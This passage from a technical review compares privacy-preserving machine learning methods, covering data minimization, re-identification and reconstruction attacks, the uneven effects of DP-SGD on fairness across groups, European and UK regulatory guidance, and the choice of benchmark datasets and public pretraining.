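Differentially private (DP) training limits what the finished model reveals, but the hospital may need full records from more patients to make up for the noise it adds. The hospital can recover some accuracy by leaving out irrelevant attributes, and so collecting less about each patient. The DP guarantee doesn't cover the data that new patients submit.

A form that offers age ranges protects patients even from the hospital, because nobody receives their exact ages. A membership test on the finished model would largely miss this benefit, since it measures whether a record was in the training data, not how much detail the record held. The usual methods for choosing the ranges also learn from exact records, so some patients have to give their exact ages so that later ones don't. The hospital could collect even less by asking each patient a few basic questions and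 adding more only when the model's prediction is still uncertain, but some patients would then face several rounds of questions.

Encrypted computation keeps accuracy nearly intact but takes more time and bandwidth. Patients need devices that can encrypt their data, and under secure multi-party computation those devices must also take part in the calculation. Staab and colleagues judge the computing and communication load too high for many large-scale uses. Dropping or simplifying attributes reduces the load noticeably.

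Encryption also leaves the model's outputs as revealing as before. In *How should we assess security and data minimisation in AI?*, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, describes an attack on a model that predicted doses of a blood-thinning drug. An attacker who knew some demographic details about people in the training data could infer their genetic markers, and encrypting the training would not have prevented this.

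Regulators' advice can blur the differences between methods. The ICO's *Data minimisation*, part of an audit toolkit, recommends differential privacy, homomorphic encryption and federated learning as a group for training on decentralized data without exposing raw information. That description is wrong for differentially private training in its usual form, where the organization training the model sees every raw record. An auditor who treated the three as equivalent could approve a system that gives patients no protection from the hospital or its cloud provider.

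### How much data is necessary

Data minimization rests on the expectation that holding less data means less risk. Ganesh, Shokri and colleagues (2024), in *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning*, tested that expectation by turning the legal word "necessary" into an optimization problem. Take a table of n people and p attributes, and a grid B of the same shape, with a 1 for each value the organization keeps and a blank for each value it removes. The task is to find the grid with the fewest 1s for which

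J(model trained on the kept values) − J(model trained on all values) ≤ α,

where J is a model's average error on the original data and α is the loss of performance the organization will accept. The grid can differ from person to person. A lender might need one applicant's medical history and not another's.

Nobody can check every grid, since 100 people with ten attributes each already allow 2^1000 grids. Ganesh and colleagues compared three algorithms that search for a good grid with three simpler methods: dropping the least useful attributes, dropping random people, and dropping random values. They used records of 11,162 people from a bank's telemarketing campaign and 1,797 small images of handwritten digits, and set aside a quarter of each dataset for training.

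Most of the data was unnecessary. On the bank data, the best algorithm kept 18.75% of the values at a 2% loss of accuracy, and 6.25% at a 5% loss. But different runs kept different values. In five runs that each removed 75% of the values, the overlap between any two runs was at most 25.51%. If that figure is a share of the kept values, two random selections would overlap about as much. A critic could therefore challenge a bank's claim that its dataset was the necessary minimum by producing an equally small dataset with mostly different values.

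They then measured two risks, assuming that someone had stolen the reduced table. In a re-identification attack, the thief has outside records about known people and ranks the stolen records by how well they match each person. The score is the average of 1/rank, where rank is the true record's place in the list, so a true record in fourth place earns 0.25. In a reconstruction attack, the thief fills in the missing values. The score is the average of

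e^(−distance between the real record and the reconstructed one),

which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and about 0.37 at a distance of 1.

Removing data did not reduce either risk proportionally. For the digits, the re-identification score stayed close to 1 under most methods even when only about 20% of the values remained, because each image has so many pixels that a fifth of them can still identify it. Dropping the least useful attributes did little to prevent re-identification in either dataset, because the remaining attributes were enough to identify people. Dropping random people worked much better, because an attacker can't re-identify someone whose record has been removed.

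Reconstruction succeeds because attributes are correlated. The attacker in the experiment filled each gap with the most likely value given the remaining attributes, using averages and correlations from public data. Ganesh and colleagues used the same technique to fill gaps before training their models. This probably explains much of the mismatch, because when a missing value is easy to predict from the others, its absence does little to harm the model's performance or hinder the attacker.

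The results also differed between the two risks. The digits were harder than the bank data to protect against re-identification but easier to protect against reconstruction. One of the search algorithms, which replaces the training step with an approximate formula, reduced re-identification risk on the bank data more consistently than the other two, but it left higher reconstruction risk on both datasets. Anyone relying on a benchmark with only one of these scores would have chosen or rejected that algorithm depending on the score.

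The absolute scores are less reliable than this disagreement. The thief in the re-identification test already had a complete copy of the original attributes, which few real thieves would have. The reconstruction score has no baseline for people outside the data, so a thief could score above zero by guessing the population average for everyone, even if the organization had deleted every value. But subtracting that baseline would lower every score equally, so it wouldn't change the methods' order.

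Ganesh and colleagues also showed that minimization algorithms can reduce these risks if they are designed to. They added a penalty for attributes with many distinct values, such as phone numbers, which make people easy to identify. On the digits, this cut re-identification risk by more than half with the same loss of accuracy. Reducing reconstruction risk required a different penalty, on attributes that correlate strongly with others, and the improvement was smaller. A designer who wants minimization to protect people therefore has to decide which attack to protect them from.

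### Why reconstruction scores resist averaging

Reconstruction is the most common privacy test in research that deals explicitly with data minimization. Researchers usually train a neural network to predict the original values from the reduced ones and report how often it is right. Like other attack scores, the result is only a lower limit on the risk, and a low average does not guarantee any individual patient's privacy.

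Averaging an attacker's accuracy across attributes can also hide what a method reveals. If half the patients smoke, an attacker who knows nothing will guess a patient's smoking status correctly 50% of the time, but might guess an exact age correctly only 2% of the time. Suppose one version of the hospital's form lets an attacker recover smoking status for 90% of patients and exact age for 10%, while another version gives 50% for each. Both average 50%, but the second reveals the exact ages of half the patients and nothing about smoking.

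Subtracting the guessing rates leaves the two forms tied at an average gain of 24 points, because the rates are the same for both. If each gain is instead divided by the room for improvement, the first form scores 44% and the second 24%, so the first looks worse. But this is only because the formula gives more weight to a large gain on an attribute that is easy to guess than to a large gain on one that is hard to guess. The formula doesn't account for whether patients would rather hide their smoking or their age.

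For rare conditions, raw accuracy is as misleading here as it is when it measures utility. Researchers also have to decide what counts as success, since an age guess off by one year may be good enough for an insurer. Staab and colleagues recommend reporting the rate for every attribute next to any average. That is sensible, but the hospital still has to weigh the rates against each other.

### What the law leaves open

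The EU's General Data Protection Regulation limits personal data to what is necessary for its purpose, and California's law adds that the use must be proportionate. Staab and colleagues define necessary data as the smallest set of attributes or records that reaches an acceptable level of performance, and proportionality as requiring that any further data bring a meaningful gain. Their formula for necessity contains a number, α, that the law doesn't specify. What counts as acceptable or meaningful depends on what the model is for. If exact ages raise accuracy from 84% to 84.5%, a hospital with 10,000 patients gets 50 more predictions right. That might justify collecting exact ages if the predictions catch cancers, but probably not if they decide who gets an appointment reminder.

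European regulators addressed these questions in two drafts that the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the EU's joint body of data protection authorities, adopted for consultation on July 7, 2026. According to the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), minimization does not forbid training on large volumes of data. The EDPB says developers should work out what data they need before collecting it, and should consider using synthetic data instead. That order is hard to follow with the optimization approach, which requires the whole dataset to identify which values were unnecessary. A hospital could run the search on a small pilot group, but the results might not apply to later patients.

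Under the same draft's necessity test, companies that rely on "legitimate interest" as their legal basis must check whether an equally effective and less intrusive method exists. Read strictly, "equally effective" means an α of zero, since a method that loses two points of accuracy is less effective. The company must then weigh its interest against people's rights, which requires more than an accuracy figure.

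Anonymity depends on context too. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), the same records can be anonymous for one organization and personal data for another. If the hospital sends records without identifying details to an independent research institute, their status depends on whether the institute could identify anyone. A cloud provider working on the hospital's instructions would have to treat the same records as personal data if the hospital could identify anyone, even if the provider could not. No score computed from the table alone could distinguish the two cases.

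Under the draft, data counts as anonymous if it meets three criteria: no record is unique, nobody can link records to other data about the same person, and nobody can draw specific and meaningful inferences about an individual. Data that fails any of these needs further analysis. The chance of identification must be insignificant but doesn't have to be zero.

The EDPB's position gives each side of the measurement dispute some support. An inference doesn't count against a dataset's anonymity if it would work equally well without the person's record, which is the reasoning behind disclosure tests. The dataset is anonymous only if everyone in it is protected, and an attack can succeed by identifying one person, which supports researchers who test the most exposed records. But in one of the EDPB's examples, an attack that correctly infers one employee's salary doesn't count because the attacker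 can't tell which guess is right. Similarly, a membership attack that makes many false accusations is little threat to anyone.

British guidance is similar. The ICO's *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?* places identifiability on a spectrum, requires the risk of identification to be "sufficiently remote", and makes whether data is anonymous depend on who holds it. The guidance dates from March 2025, according to RPC's *ICO publishes new guidance on anonymisation and pseudonymisation*, but is under review because of a data law passed that June. Arnold & Porter's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) reported that the regulator was still preparing a statutory code on AI and automated decisions in August 2026.

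### Choosing the test

Supporters of a common measure can reasonably reply that if every result depends on context, each developer can choose the context in which its product does best. A company selling feature selection could advertise the share of data it removes, while one selling the approximate search algorithm could publish its re-identification results on the bank data and leave out reconstruction. Both claims would be true, but a hospital couldn't use them to compare the products.

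The EDPB sees a related danger in its own approach. An assessor who considers each recipient separately may wrongly conclude that data is anonymous because they don't know what one of the recipients can do. The draft describes this as an honest mistake, but a developer selling a product has less reason to look for such recipients. As a cautious alternative, the draft lets organizations ignore the differences between recipients and treat the data as personal if anyone could identify a person from it. This is harder to manipulate, but it may lead a hospital to withhold data that it could have shared safely.

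Staab and colleagues themselves want standard metrics and datasets, so rejecting a single score doesn't require rejecting standards. One compromise is to fix the threat model for each comparison. Suppose the attacker has stolen the table that the hospital prepared for the cloud provider, knows each patient's age, sex and ZIP code, and wants the diagnosis. Researchers can then score coarsening, feature selection, synthetic data and record selection on the same scale. Encryption scores almost perfectly, because a thief without the key can't read the table. DP training scores no better than no protection, because it adds noise during training and leaves the table unchanged.

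If the attacker can only query the finished model and wants to know who was in the training data, DP training moves to or near the top of the ranking, and encryption scores the same as no protection. The order should reverse when the attacker changes, and a single ranking cannot show that.

Fixing the threat model answers the objection that context matters, since every score comes with its context. It answers the objection about cherry-picking only if someone other than the developers chooses the threat model (the attacker's position, knowledge and goal). Developers would also have to publish results for all six positions, including those where their method gives no protection, and state how many people's full records the method needs. Without that number, DP training would get credit for protecting the model, but the extra patients whose records it needs would not be counted.

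The hospital would still have to decide which attacker matters most. A successful attack can also do more harm on one dataset than on another, even if the privacy scores are the same. As the ICO points out, membership in a training set drawn from the general population reveals little, while membership in one made up of dementia or HIV patients reveals a diagnosis. Staff at a dementia clinic and researchers running a national health survey could therefore reasonably choose different methods based on identical results.

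## Whether the choice of fairness measure changes the verdict

A hospital that has chosen a privacy method and the kind of attacker to defend against still has to check whether the method treats its patients equally. Researchers have studied this mostly for DP-SGD, and their answers conflict, partly because they measure different things. Most compare how well the private model works for each group, while a few compare how well the method protects each group from attack.

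### Why clipping and noise hurt some groups more

*Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2019) compares the accuracy of models trained with and without DP-SGD across groups. One model classified faces by gender after training on 29,500 lighter-skinned faces and 500 darker-skinned ones. Another classified tweets by sentiment after training on 60,000 tweets in Standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English. In both cases, DP-SGD reduced accuracy more for the smaller group.

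Their most detailed experiment used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They cut the number of eights in the training data from 5,851 to 500 and left about 6,000 of each other digit. An ordinary model recognized 97% of the eights and 99% of the twos. A model trained with DP-SGD at an epsilon of 6.23 recognized 77% of the eights and 98% of the twos.

The loss comes from clipping and noise together. With only one of them, the model still recognized 93% of the eights. Early in ordinary training, the average gradient for the eights had a length of 12, against less than 3 for the other digits, because the model had trained on few eights and had learned little about them. Clipping every gradient to a length of 1 removes this extra influence. A batch of 256 pictures contains two or three eights and about 28 twos, so after clipping the eights can contribute at most two or three units to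 a step, and the twos about 28. The noise in any one direction has a standard deviation of 0.8, which is enough to obscure the contribution of the eights but not that of the twos. Training the private model for longer didn't close the gap.

Clipping can also change the direction of a step, which *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment* (2022) treats as the main cause of the problem. Suppose one eight pulls the model 12 units east and three twos each pull it one unit north. The combined pull is mostly east. If each pull is clipped to one unit, the total becomes one unit east and three north, so the model mostly learns about twos.

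Larger groups can be at risk too. *Differential Privacy and Fairness in Decisions and Learning Tasks* (2022), a survey, cites evidence that group size may not be the main factor, and that noise does more damage to examples near the boundary between two predictions. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026), a theoretical study, traces the unequal harm to clipping, unequal group sizes and differences in the groups' features. A hospital could therefore collect the same number of records from two groups and still find that DP-SGD hurts one of them more.

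Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov measured fairness by the gap in accuracy between groups and left other measures to later work. Some researchers also use accuracy, but compare how much of it each group loses when privacy protection is added. The two measures can disagree. Suppose accuracy falls from 90% to 80% for one group and from 80% to 78% for another. The first group loses eight points more than the second, which looks unfair, but the gap between the groups shrinks from ten points to two.

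### The claim that tuning removes the effect

Santana de Oliveira, Kaplan and colleagues (2023) argued in *An Empirical Analysis of Fairness Notions under Differential Privacy* that earlier studies had tested badly tuned private models. Earlier researchers had usually chosen settings such as the learning rate, batch size and number of layers to suit an ordinary model, then switched on DP-SGD without changing them. The private model performed much worse than it could have, and the researchers attributed this to privacy.

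They also criticized earlier studies for rarely using the tables of data about real people that fairness researchers rely on, and for often leaving out small minorities. Some experiments treated a class, such as the digit eight, as if it were a group of people, and made it rare artificially.

Santana de Oliveira and colleagues tuned private and ordinary models separately on five tabular datasets covering income (two datasets), employment, bar exam results and re-arrests. They kept the small groups formed by combining race and sex. With the private models, the gaps in demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity usually shrank or stayed negligible compared with the ordinary models. They concluded that DP-SGD does not systematically widen the differences between groups.

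But they had also changed the measure. Most earlier work compared accuracy, while they compared AUC and did not examine the accuracy gap. Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025), in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, noticed this and reanalyzed the published results. Before any tuning, DP-SGD had significantly worsened only 7 of the 20 combinations of dataset and fairness measure, so there was less damage to repair than had been assumed. Tuning repaired five of the seven, but not the AUC gap on Adult, a table of 1994 US census records used to predict who earns more than $50,000, or the predictive parity gap on the bar exam data. These results support the weaker claim that tuning often helps.

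### Six datasets, several measures

Demelius and colleagues then ran their own experiments on six datasets, with an epsilon of 5. They compared men and women in Adult, the bar exam data (LSAC) and the re-arrest data (COMPAS). They also compared people with and without vision difficulty in a US employment survey, people with and without glasses in CelebA (celebrity photographs), and twos with artificially rare eights in MNIST. They tried all 384 combinations of DP-SGD settings on the three smaller tabular datasets and a random 150 on each of the other three.

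The table shows where DP-SGD significantly widened a gap when run with the settings that worked best for an ordinary model. The team chose those settings for accuracy, except in the two AUC rows, where they chose them for the measure in that row. AUC-PR, the area under the precision-recall curve, is similar to AUC but focuses on the positive cases.

| Gap between groups | Adult | LSAC | COMPAS | Employment | CelebA | MNIST |
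|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Wider | No | Wider | No | Wider | Wider |
| AUC | No | No | Wider | Wider | Wider | Wider |
| AUC-PR | No | Wider | Wider | Wider | Wider | Wider |
| Demographic parity | Wider | No | No | Wider | No | Not applicable |
| Equalized odds | Wider | No | No | Wider | Wider | Not applicable |
| Predictive parity | No | No | Undefined | No | No | Wider |

On every dataset except MNIST, whether DP-SGD made the model less fair depended on the fairness measure. The choice of settings also mattered. The demographic parity gap widened on Adult only with settings chosen for accuracy, and on COMPAS only with settings chosen for AUC.

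Some of this could be chance, since the team trained each model only five times and did not correct for running many tests. But they found 29 significant increases in 65 fairness comparisons, and chance alone would produce about three. A finding of no significant increase is weaker evidence, because five runs can easily miss a small effect.

On Adult, the accuracy gap grew from 11.3 to 12.0 points, while the AUC gap went from 0.048 to 0.047. AUC depends only on how a model ranks people, while accuracy also depends on the cutoff between a yes and a no. Noise can shift that cutoff without changing the ranking much.

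The Adult figures also show that two fairness gaps can both widen while disadvantaging different groups. Only 12% of the women earn more than $50,000, against 31% of the men. If the ordinary model were more accurate for men, the 11-point accuracy gap would mean that it was right about only 78% of women. It could be right about 88% of them by predicting a low income for every woman. So it must be more accurate for women, and the wider accuracy gap under DP-SGD mainly reflects worse predictions about men. The demographic parity gap also widened, from 17.1 to 18.3 points, but it almost certainly disadvantages women, for whom the model predicts high incomes less often.

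COMPAS gives the sharpest contrast.

| Percentage points, except overall accuracy (%) | Ordinary model, tuned | Private model, same settings | Private model, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 65.3 | 54.6 | 64.8 |
| Accuracy gap | 4.9 | 11.5 | 2.7 |
| Demographic parity gap | 26.4 | 5.0 | 27.0 |
| Equalized odds gap | 24.4 | 7.3 | 28.5 |

About 52% of the people in the data were not re-arrested, so the untuned private model was barely better than one that predicts "no re-arrest" for everyone. A model that gives everyone the same answer satisfies demographic parity and equalized odds perfectly. Tuning made the predictions useful again but also brought back the differences between men and women. By the accuracy gap, tuning made the private model fairer than the ordinary one, but by demographic parity, it made the model more than five times as unfair as before. Readers need the overall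 accuracy to interpret either result.

Elsewhere, tuning often failed to improve fairness, although it raised overall accuracy on all six datasets. Private training had widened the accuracy gap on four of them, and tuning brought the gap back to the ordinary model's level only on COMPAS. On MNIST, the gap was 8.8 points for the ordinary model, 33.4 for the private model before tuning and 36.3 after. On CelebA, the figures were 5.4, 9.1 and 9.3. In the employment data, tuning improved none of the fairness measures.

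Demelius and colleagues still recommend tuning the private model directly. When they did, models with similar accuracy also had similar accuracy gaps, while settings reused from ordinary models gave erratic results. They also tested a variant of DP-SGD that scales all gradients down together, which preserves the direction of each step. After tuning, this variant cut the MNIST gap to 25.6 points, still almost three times the ordinary model's gap. The only other dataset on which it significantly narrowed the accuracy gap was CelebA.

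Tuning also reduces privacy, and the final model's epsilon of 5 doesn't account for this. Papernot and Steinke (2021), in *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy*, showed that the choice of settings can itself reveal something about the training data. Simply adding the epsilons of 384 private runs would give a total of 1,920, but they proved that, under certain assumptions, the true privacy loss from picking the best run is modest as long as every trial run is private. *Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025) reports that, at a fixed epsilon, the usual ways of tuning for utility, such as larger batches and more training steps, also increased the leakage that tests could detect. A developer who tunes a private model to make it fairer may therefore lose some privacy without any change in the reported epsilon.

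### How fairness changes with epsilon

Stronger privacy should make a model less fair if noise hurts some groups more than others. But very strong privacy makes predictions nearly random, and random predictions treat all groups alike. So there is no reason to expect fairness to rise or fall steadily as privacy gets stronger.

Sanchez, Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *FAIRPLAI*, measured the demographic parity gap on five datasets at epsilons from 0.1 to 10. As privacy weakened, the gap fell from 24 points to 7 on COMPAS and from 10 to 2 on Portuguese students' grades. It stayed between 16 and 22 points on Adult, stayed low on a diabetes survey, and went up and down on data from an HIV drug trial.

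The paper's summary says disparities shrank as privacy got stronger, but they grew on COMPAS and the student data. The paper's accuracy figures for Adult also conflict. A chart shows 54% to 68%, worse than the 75% from predicting a low income for everyone, while a table gives 82% at an epsilon of 1. The study is reasonable evidence that the direction of privacy's effect on disparities varies between datasets, but its individual numbers are not safe to compare with those from other studies.

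The effect also depends on where the noise is added. Ghoukasian and Asoodeh (2025), in *Optimal Fairness under Local Differential Privacy*, add it to the group label before training. In the simplest version, each person reports their true group with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1) and the other group otherwise. At an epsilon of 1, 73% of the labels are correct. If the groups are the same size and their outcomes differ by 20 points, the difference in the noisy data is only about 9 points, which gives a model trained on that data less basis for treating the groups differently. Several studies that Ghoukasian and Asoodeh review found that adding this noise improves fairness with little loss of accuracy, although one theoretical analysis identified conditions under which it reduces fairness. The method protects much less than DP-SGD because it hides only a person's group label.

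### Equal protection from attack

A model can be equally accurate for two groups and still put one of them at greater privacy risk. Calvi, Malgieri and Kotzinos (2024) cite evidence in *The unfair side of Privacy Enhancing Technologies* that attackers can more easily re-identify people from legally protected groups in anonymized data.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection*, propose a measure for this called group privacy risk parity. They start with a membership attack on a single record i, which is right with probability Acc_i. The record's risk is the attacker's advantage over guessing:

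Adv_i = 2 × Acc_i − 1.

A group's risk is the average risk of its members, and the disparity Δ is the highest group risk minus the lowest. If Δ is zero, all groups have the same average risk.

The result depends on the attack's error threshold. An average-case audit uses one threshold for all records, or one for each group. A worst-case audit sets a separate threshold for each record by training models that differ only in that record. With 400 models per record, auditing 600 pictures this way would require training 240,000 models.

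Yang and colleagues found an approximation to the full audit that takes less computation. They train models in pairs and randomly assign each audited record to one model in each pair, so all 400 models can be used to audit every record. In a test on 600 MNIST pictures, the approximation's average result was within one percentage point of the full audit's, although results for individual pictures varied more.

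They then audited an image classifier trained on MNIST, treating the ten digits as groups. DP-SGD had an epsilon of 10.

| Audit | Δ, ordinary training (points) | Δ, DP-SGD (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold for all records | 2.452 | 2.625 |
| One threshold per group | 1.248 | 1.254 |
| One threshold per record | 4.920 | 3.540 |

Protection was less equal with DP-SGD than with ordinary training under both average-case audits, but more equal under the near-worst-case audit. The average-case differences are small, at 0.173 and 0.006 points, and the second is practically a tie. The near-worst-case difference is 1.38 points, well outside the variation between runs. DP-SGD also had the smaller disparity on the three other datasets in the main comparison. On Adult, for example, Δ fell from 0.42 to 0.27 points. So on the same dataset, DP-SGD widened the accuracy gap in one study and made protection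 from attack more equal in another, though the studies used different models and epsilons.

The strictest audit sets a threshold for every record, but the measure still averages the results within each group, so it has the same problem that Aerni and colleagues found with average attack scores. For example, an attacker might have an advantage of 2% against every patient in one group of 1,000. In a second group of the same size, the attacker might identify ten patients with certainty and have an advantage of 1% against the rest. The averages are 2% and 1.99%, so Δ is almost zero, even though ten people in the second group have no protection.

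Yang and colleagues also found that groups with larger gradients are more exposed, because they influence the model more. They propose a version of DP-SGD that clips those groups' gradients more strictly. On MNIST, it reduced Δ from 3.54 to 2.92 points, but accuracy fell from 94.5% to 92.6%. On Adult and a law school dataset, accuracy hardly changed.

That remedy for unequal privacy conflicts with the goal of equal accuracy. In Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's experiment, the eights had the largest gradients, and the model recognized them less accurately because clipping removed most of their influence. Clipping them harder should protect their privacy better but make the model even worse at recognizing them. Yang and colleagues report that their version did not make outcomes less fair than standard DP-SGD, so the conflict may be small in practice. But a designer who wants both privacy and accuracy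 to be fair can't assume that making one fairer will make the other fairer.

### Checking fairness requires group labels

All these experiments used data that recorded which group each person, picture or digit belonged to. A hospital may lack that information, because data minimization discourages collecting it and anonymization often removes it. If the hospital never asks patients their ethnicity, it can't calculate an accuracy gap between ethnic groups. The remedy that clips some groups harder also requires group labels during training.

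Removing group labels doesn't make a model fair, since other attributes can stand in for them, and it can also make the model less able to predict outcomes. Santana de Oliveira and colleagues tried leaving out race and sex but restored both because AUC fell so much on all five datasets.

US federal agencies have run into this problem. The Privacy Act of 1974 requires them to collect only the personal information they need, and the Paperwork Reduction Act of 1980 makes it slow to add a question to a form. A 2021 executive order required agencies to check whether their programs treated groups equitably. *The Privacy-Bias Trade-Off* (Gupta, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports that 21 of the 25 agencies that filed plans named missing demographic data as a substantial barrier. Eight planned to change their forms, four to link records with other sources, and one to estimate the missing values. As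 late as 2022, the Department of Agriculture used "visual observation" to record the race of people who had not stated it.

Gupta and colleagues describe several causes besides data minimization: outdated computer systems, fear of lawsuits, and worries that questions about race would discourage people from taking part. Other laws forbid collecting the data at all, as the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does for many farm and small business loans.

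European law creates a similar conflict. Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to examine their training data for possible bias. Calvi and colleagues point out that this may be impossible if another organization anonymized the data before the provider received it. The Act lets providers use sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect bias, but this doesn't help if that data has been removed. However, Calvi and colleagues also cite one study in which anonymization barely changed the statistical bias in a dataset, and they note that pseudonymized data, where codes replace names, can keep the sensitive labels.

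Gupta and colleagues argue that group labels can count as necessary data, because an agency can't serve people equitably without them. They would give the labels only to a separate unit that checks for bias. In their example, the Treasury's tax analysts could see census data on race, but the staff who choose whom to audit could not. Calvi and colleagues mention a technical alternative, secure multi-party computation, which can certify that a model meets a fairness criterion without revealing anyone's group.

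An auditor can also use noisy group labels and correct for the noise if they know how often people report the wrong group. With two groups of equal size, an epsilon of 1, and a model that doesn't use the label, the true gap is the measured gap divided by 0.46. The correction more than doubles the margin of error, so the auditor needs nearly five times as many people to match the precision of accurate labels.

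Even with accurate labels, a test set may include too few people from a small group to measure a model's accuracy for them reliably. In the employment data that Demelius and colleagues used, about 2% of people had vision difficulty. At that rate, a hospital that tested a model on 1,000 patients would have about 20 with vision difficulty, and its estimate of the model's accuracy for them would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. With noisy labels at an epsilon of 1, only about one in twenty of the patients labeled as having vision difficulty would have it.

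## Whether results on one dataset hold on another

A hospital choosing a privacy method has to rely partly on experiments run by others on other data. Those experiments help only if a method that did well on photographs or census records also does well on patient records. Researchers have rarely checked this, because people who develop different kinds of methods tend to use different datasets.

Staab and colleagues listed the datasets commonly used for each family of methods, and the table below gives a selection. "Explicit minimization" means studies that set out to apply the legal principle, rather than those whose methods reduce data as a side effect.

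| Kind of data | Examples | Methods that researchers often test on it |
|---|---|---|
| Small images | CIFAR-10, MNIST | Federated learning, DP, encrypted computation, synthetic data, distillation, record selection |
| Faces | CelebA, FairFace | DP, fair representations, synthetic data |
| Census tables | Adult, Folktables | DP, encrypted computation, anonymization, fair representations, synthetic data, feature selection, explicit minimization |
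| Financial and medical tables | LendingClub, MIMIC-III | DP, encrypted computation, anonymization, synthetic data, feature selection, explicit minimization |
| Short texts to classify | AG News, GLUE | Synthetic data, distillation |
| Social networks | Facebook and Twitter graphs | Anonymization |
| Ratings and reviews | MovieLens | Explicit minimization |

Federated learning and feature selection have no kind of data in common, even in the full list, and neither do distillation and anonymization. DP has at least one kind of data in common with each of the four. Someone could therefore compare feature selection with distillation indirectly, by testing feature selection against DP on census records and distillation against DP on small images, but only if DP performed about equally well on both kinds of data.

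### Why methods stay in their own domains

Some methods work only on certain kinds of data. To apply k-anonymity, a hospital needs attributes that it can make coarser, such as age and ZIP code. It also needs one row per person, because a group of k records doesn't hide a patient if all of them belong to that patient. A photograph has no columns, so the hospital would have to blur faces instead. Fair-representation methods try to remove information about a protected attribute such as sex. They need data that records the attribute, so researchers test them on census tables and labeled photographs of faces.

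Explicit minimization studies use almost only tables and ratings. Staab and colleagues attribute this to the studies' similarity to feature selection and record selection, and worry that the findings won't carry over to images and text. Even film ratings differ from a hospital's table, because each user has rated a different set of films.

The computation required restricts the choice further. Encrypted training is still limited to simple models, so researchers test it on small problems. In *SoK: Privacy-Preserving Collaborative Tree-based Model Learning*, Chatel, Pyrgelis and colleagues (2021) reviewed 103 papers on training decision trees without exposing the data. Most of the methods build on an old algorithm, ID3, and handle only categories, so a hospital would have to convert ages into ranges before using them. Some papers also change the formula that decides where a tree splits. The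 usual formula contains logarithms, while an alternative, the Gini index, needs only addition and multiplication, which are much easier to do on encrypted numbers.

The most relevant test data for a hospital would be other hospitals' records, but these are hard to obtain. Chatel and colleagues point out that a single institution may have too few patients with a rare disease to train a good model, and privacy law forbids it from sharing records that haven't been properly anonymized or pseudonymized.

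### What the usual test sets contain

Hardly any of the photographs in CIFAR-10 or the digits in MNIST could harm someone if they leaked. These datasets are still useful for studying memorization, because a model can memorize a picture of a boat as easily as a medical scan. They are less useful for predicting how much accuracy a hospital would lose by using a privacy-preserving method, since that depends on how hard its task is and how many patients it has.

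Adult describes real people, but its records date from 1994 and it has only one standard task. A researcher who uses only Adult can't tell whether a finding reflects the method or that sample and its $50,000 income cutoff. Folktables, which Ding, Hardt and colleagues released in 2021, draws on the American Community Survey, a large annual survey by the US Census Bureau. It offers several tasks, including predicting income, employment and health insurance coverage. Researchers can move the income cutoff, or train a model on one state or year and test it on another, to see whether a result still holds. These tests cover only US survey data.

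MIMIC is a family of medical datasets, including intensive-care records and chest X-rays, from a Boston hospital. To get the data, researchers must complete a training course and sign an agreement not to share it. A benchmark could use MIMIC as a test set, but every team would have to apply for access because the benchmark's organizers couldn't hand out the records.

### The argument against public pretraining

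Many of the best DP results come from models that first learn from public data without privacy protection. Developers then adapt the model to the private data with DP-SGD, a step called fine-tuning. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022) argue in *Position* that the standard tests probably make this approach look more useful than it is.

Pretraining on public data can improve accuracy greatly. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, private training without public data reaches about 39% accuracy at an epsilon of 8. After pretraining a model on four billion web images, researchers reached 86.8% at an epsilon of 1, about as good as the best non-private model trained on ImageNet alone.

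Tramèr and colleagues object that the "private" pictures in such tests closely resemble the public ones. Researchers often pretrain on ImageNet and then treat CIFAR-10 as private, even though ImageNet includes every CIFAR-10 class. The model has already been trained to recognize cats, for example, and only has to adjust to smaller pictures. OpenAI's CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned web images, gets 96.2% on CIFAR-10 without training on any of its pictures, which amounts to an epsilon of zero. The best models trained on CIFAR-10 alone reach about 99%, so private training can add at most three points.

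Results from different papers are also hard to compare because researchers don't agree on which public data to use. For CIFAR-10, they have used all of ImageNet, 2,000 random ImageNet pictures, the similar dataset CIFAR-100, and a single image designed for the purpose. Some studies treated a private collection owned by Google as the public dataset and ImageNet, which any researcher can download, as the private one.

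Tramèr and colleagues expect much sensitive data to look unlike anything on the web. They cite a large web-trained model that scored 59.6% on a set of medical images, slightly better than guessing. They acknowledge that public data might instead represent most sensitive tasks well. A later version of their paper cites 2023 experiments in which Berrada and colleagues pretrained on large public collections, fine-tuned on chest X-rays with DP, and came fairly close to the best non-private results. But that study did not include a model trained privately from scratch, so it couldn't show how much the pretraining had helped.

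The paper's main objection is that private fine-tuning doesn't protect the data used in pretraining. GPT-2, an early language model, memorized a man's phone number from a web page. If a company fine-tunes GPT-2 on its customers' messages at an epsilon of 0.1 and advertises the result as private, the model can still reveal that number, because the guarantee covers only the messages. Tramèr and colleagues add that the largest pretrained models don't fit on a phone, so users have to send their data to a server.

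### Two medical datasets, two rankings

Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues, including Tramèr and Kamath, tested this argument on medical images in *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification* (2026). They trained the same twelve kinds of model on two datasets. EyePACS has 35,126 training scans of retinas, graded by the severity of diabetic eye disease. CheXpert has 224,316 chest X-rays from 64,540 patients, labeled for five conditions.

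The table gives the AUC for six of them at an epsilon of 3. Wide-ResNet is a standard image network. The "fixed filters" are mathematical functions chosen in advance, so they reveal nothing about anyone's data.

| Model | Public data | Retina scans | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet, all layers fine-tuned | ImageNet | 0.792 | 0.794 |
| Wide-ResNet, new last layer only | ImageNet | 0.687 | 0.753 |
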